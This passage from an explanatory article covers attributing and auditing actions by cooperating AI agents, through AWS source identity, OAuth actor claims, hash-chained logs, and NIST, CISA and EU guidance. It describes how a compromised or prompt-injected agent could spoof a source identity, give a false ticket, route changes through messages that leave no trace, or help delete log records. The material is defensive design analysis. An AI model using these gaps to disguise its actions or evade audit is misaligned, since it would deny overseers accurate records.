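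Even a distinctive session name applies to only one step, because each role assumption sets a new name. In the example, Intake could call its Records session "lookup" and its Deploy session "maintenance".

Sharing a person's credentials with an agent causes similar confusion, because the agent's commands may be logged as that person's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, warns that shared credentials create gaps in accountability. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

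### Source identity

The auditor can trace the file change to ticket 4812 in one step because the source identity in the table is a fixed label that stays with the session through the chain.

AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* states that when one role assumes another, the request fails unless both the caller's permissions policy and the target's trust policy allow the caller to set a source identity. If the administrator has blocked Intake's route to Deploy this way, the log should still show the refused request and the ticket number attached to it.

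AWS doesn't control the source identity, which can be any text of 2 to 64 characters that uses the permitted symbols and doesn't begin with "aws:". In AWS's example, a user called "user_1" supplies the source identity "Admin". If nothing restricted the value, an attacker who controlled Intake's requests could supply "records-maintenance" and make the chain look like routine work.

The administrator can prevent this with a condition in the Records trust policy that limits Intake to values starting with "intake-". A compromised Intake could still give the wrong ticket number, because AWS cannot check which ticket Intake is reading. Ordinary code that requests the credentials for Intake could fill in the real number, and the model would be unable to change it.

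### Actor claims in OAuth tokens

Source identity works only within AWS. For services that accept OAuth tokens, the login standard that the Model Context Protocol relies on, an extension called Token Exchange (RFC 8693) can record who is acting for whom. Suppose Alice, a customer, has authorised Intake to act for her, and Intake asks Records for help:

1. Intake sends Records a token that identifies Alice as the subject and Intake as the actor.
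2. Records sends this token to the authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, along with a token that proves its own identity.
3. The server checks both tokens against its policy and issues a new one for Records to use.

The new token can contain these claims, where "sub" means subject and "act" means actor:

```
{
  "sub": "Alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "Records",
    "act": { "sub": "Intake" }
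  }
}
```

Records is acting for Alice, and Intake acted before it. If Records passed the work to Deploy, another exchange would add one more level.

Adding a name to this list doesn't reduce what the token allows, because the permissions are in a separate part of the token, called the scope. The server can narrow the scope at each exchange, but the standard doesn't require it to. If Intake's token allows reading and updating accounts, the tokens for Records and Deploy can allow the same. Muruaga distinguishes between recording a delegation chain and attenuating it in this way. He notes that another claim, "may_act", restricts who may act for whom but also leaves the scope unchanged.

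The standard also requires a service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so the service can't refuse a production change merely because Intake appears further down the list. An AWS trust policy, by contrast, can refuse one because of its source identity.

Red Hat's demonstration goes further than the standard by combining the permissions of everyone in the chain to narrow access. Its policy engine does this, and would have to do the same calculation however the token recorded the names. The sample tokens also reverse the standard's order, with the agent as the subject and the person as the actor. An auditor who read one by the standard's rules would conclude that the person, Alice, was acting for the agent.

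The list of earlier actors is only as reliable as the servers that wrote it, because the standard does not require a separate signature for each step. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for extending and checking the list. Its six variants include ones that disclose the full chain, part of it, or only the current actor. The proposal is an early draft of a kind anyone can submit, and its June version expires in December 2026. NIST mentions another specification in development, Transaction Tokens, meant to carry authorisation details through a chain of calls and help narrow them along the way.

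### Records that an attacker cannot quietly change

A record is little use if an attacker can edit it or stop it from being made. Muruaga's design prevents the latter by blocking any action it can't record. Before an agent's action runs, the checking component stores a record of the action, the agent, its scope, the policy version, the inputs and the decision.

An auditor can then be confident that every action that passed through the component has a record. But a record doesn't prove that the action was completed, because the component writes the record first and the action may then fail. To confirm that the production file changed, the auditor would need a later entry with the outcome, or the file itself.

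To reveal edits, Muruaga links the records with a hash function, which turns any text into a short value that almost certainly changes if the text does. Each record includes the hash of the one before it:

hash of record *n* = H(contents of record *n*, hash of record *n* − 1)

Suppose the store holds five records, and an attacker changes record 3 to remove Intake's name. The hash of record 3 is now different, but record 4 still contains the old one. An auditor who recalculates the hashes in order will find the mismatch, and would also find one if the attacker had deleted record 3.

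If the attacker deletes records 4 and 5, however, records 1 to 3 still form a valid chain, and the auditor can't tell that anything is missing. Someone who controls the whole store could also change record 3 and recalculate every later hash. The auditor can detect both attacks with an outside anchor, which is a copy of the latest hash kept where the attacker can't alter it. If the anchor holds the hash of record 5 and the chain ends at record 3, the auditor knows that somebody has deleted records.

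An anchor protects only the records made before it. Suppose the company publishes a hash every 10 minutes and an attacker alters 20 customer records a minute:

actions that the attacker could hide = 20 × 10 = 200

Muruaga therefore recommends using both an anchor and a store that accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change old ones. CloudTrail has a similar optional feature, which produces a signed summary of the log files every hour and links each summary to the previous one.

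None of this makes a false entry true. If Intake supplies the wrong ticket number, the chain of hashes will preserve it perfectly.

### Whether removal makes an audit simpler

Removing the path from Records to Deploy makes production changes easier to audit. While both paths are open, a change made under the Deploy role could have started with Deploy, Records or Intake. Once the administrator closes that path and any message route, the auditor can rule out Records and Intake without reading their logs. But this removes only two chains a month and leaves the 900 from Intake to Records.

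Removing the path from Intake to Records would also eliminate those 900 chains, but the effect on attribution depends on what replaces the path. If the administrator copies the Records permissions into Intake's own role, Intake will appear directly in the log each time it uses them. That is easier to follow than a chain, but no source identity would link the lookup to a ticket, so the company would have to record the ticket number some other way.

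If the company instead gives Intake and Records a shared database account, it removes the delegation but also the evidence of which agent acted. If either agent changed a customer's address, the database log would show the same account name. OpenAI's test agents had a similar arrangement, with many workloads using one credential for the package service. The company's shared account would be an improvement if measured by the number of delegation paths, because neither agent would assume a role any more.

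Removing delegation paths helps an auditor when each agent keeps its own identity, but it can make the auditor's job harder when people replace a traceable hand-over with a shared login.

### Whether monitoring makes agents accountable

A complete log identifies the caller but doesn't show whose instruction the caller followed. A genuine ticket and a malicious one can both lead Intake to assume Records and read one account. The log entries would differ only in details such as the time, the keys and the account number. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on the guidance from CISA and its partner agencies, notes that compromised agents with excessive permissions can look legitimate in audit logs while they approve payments or steal data.

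The auditor can use source identity to find ticket 4812, but still has to work out whether the ticket caused the action. That requires the text Intake's model received, the model's output, and the tool calls that followed.

If the attack goes through a message, even this link is missing. Intake asks Records for an "urgent production fix", and Records assumes Deploy in a session of its own. CloudTrail then has entries for Records and Deploy but none that mention Intake. The company would also need to store the agents' messages, with an identifier that connects each message to the actions it led to.

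A NIST workshop in May, with more than 400 participants, reached a similar view. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the workshop found that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection. Participants recommended recording activity at the level of the model's reasoning, and discussed tracing work across agents. They also said that incidents are difficult to investigate because an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions. If an auditor gives ticket 4812 to Intake again and Intake ignores the instruction, that doesn't prove Intake ignored it the first time.

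Recorded reasoning may be unreliable as evidence because the model writes it after reading the ticket. An attacker may be able to use the ticket to influence the explanation as well as the action.

When a person approves an agent's action, the auditor can name who approved it, but that person may not have thought about the decision. NIST warns that approval fatigue undermines non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that someone can't credibly deny authorising an action. An engineer who approved the file change at 10:01 along with 30 other requests could reasonably say that the approval meant little.

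Monitoring can therefore support accountability, but the company has to decide beforehand who is responsible for each agent, because the log won't otherwise contain that person's name. One commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech argues that every agent should have a human owner who approves what it can do and which systems it can access.

### What official texts require or advise

The most detailed American requirements predate the current interest in agents. NIST's *SP 800-53* is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use to protect their systems. Several of its controls apply to this problem:

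- AC-6 calls for least privilege, for programs acting on behalf of users as well as for the users themselves. One of its enhancements calls for logging the use of privileged functions.
- AU-3 lists what a log entry must establish: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or other entities involved.
- AU-9 calls for protecting logs from unauthorised access, modification and deletion.
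- AU-10 calls for irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed specified actions. NIST's standard selections of controls include it only for high-impact systems.

An optional enhancement to AU-5 resembles Muruaga's rule, since it shuts down or restricts a system when logging fails. Under these controls, an agency would need both good logs and narrow permissions. If several agents shared a role, AU-3's identity requirement would be hard to meet.

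NIST's agent-specific work is still limited to advice and consultation. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie those actions to a human authorisation. They also asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. NIST received about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

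In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. These apply to tokens in general. The following month, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presented ten principles written for agents. As summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a tamper-evident trail that it cannot alter.

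NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle. Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments in November, and practical guidelines were to follow. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now have to use for AI.) Guidance from CISA and its partners likewise advises organisations to treat each agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges.

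The European Union's AI Act will impose binding duties on logging, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Their providers and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them a few days before that date (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

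Answering billing questions would probably not make Intake high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specifically require a log to trace delegation between agents. The only people it requires a log to identify are those who verify the results of certain systems that recognise people remotely from their faces or other biometric data.
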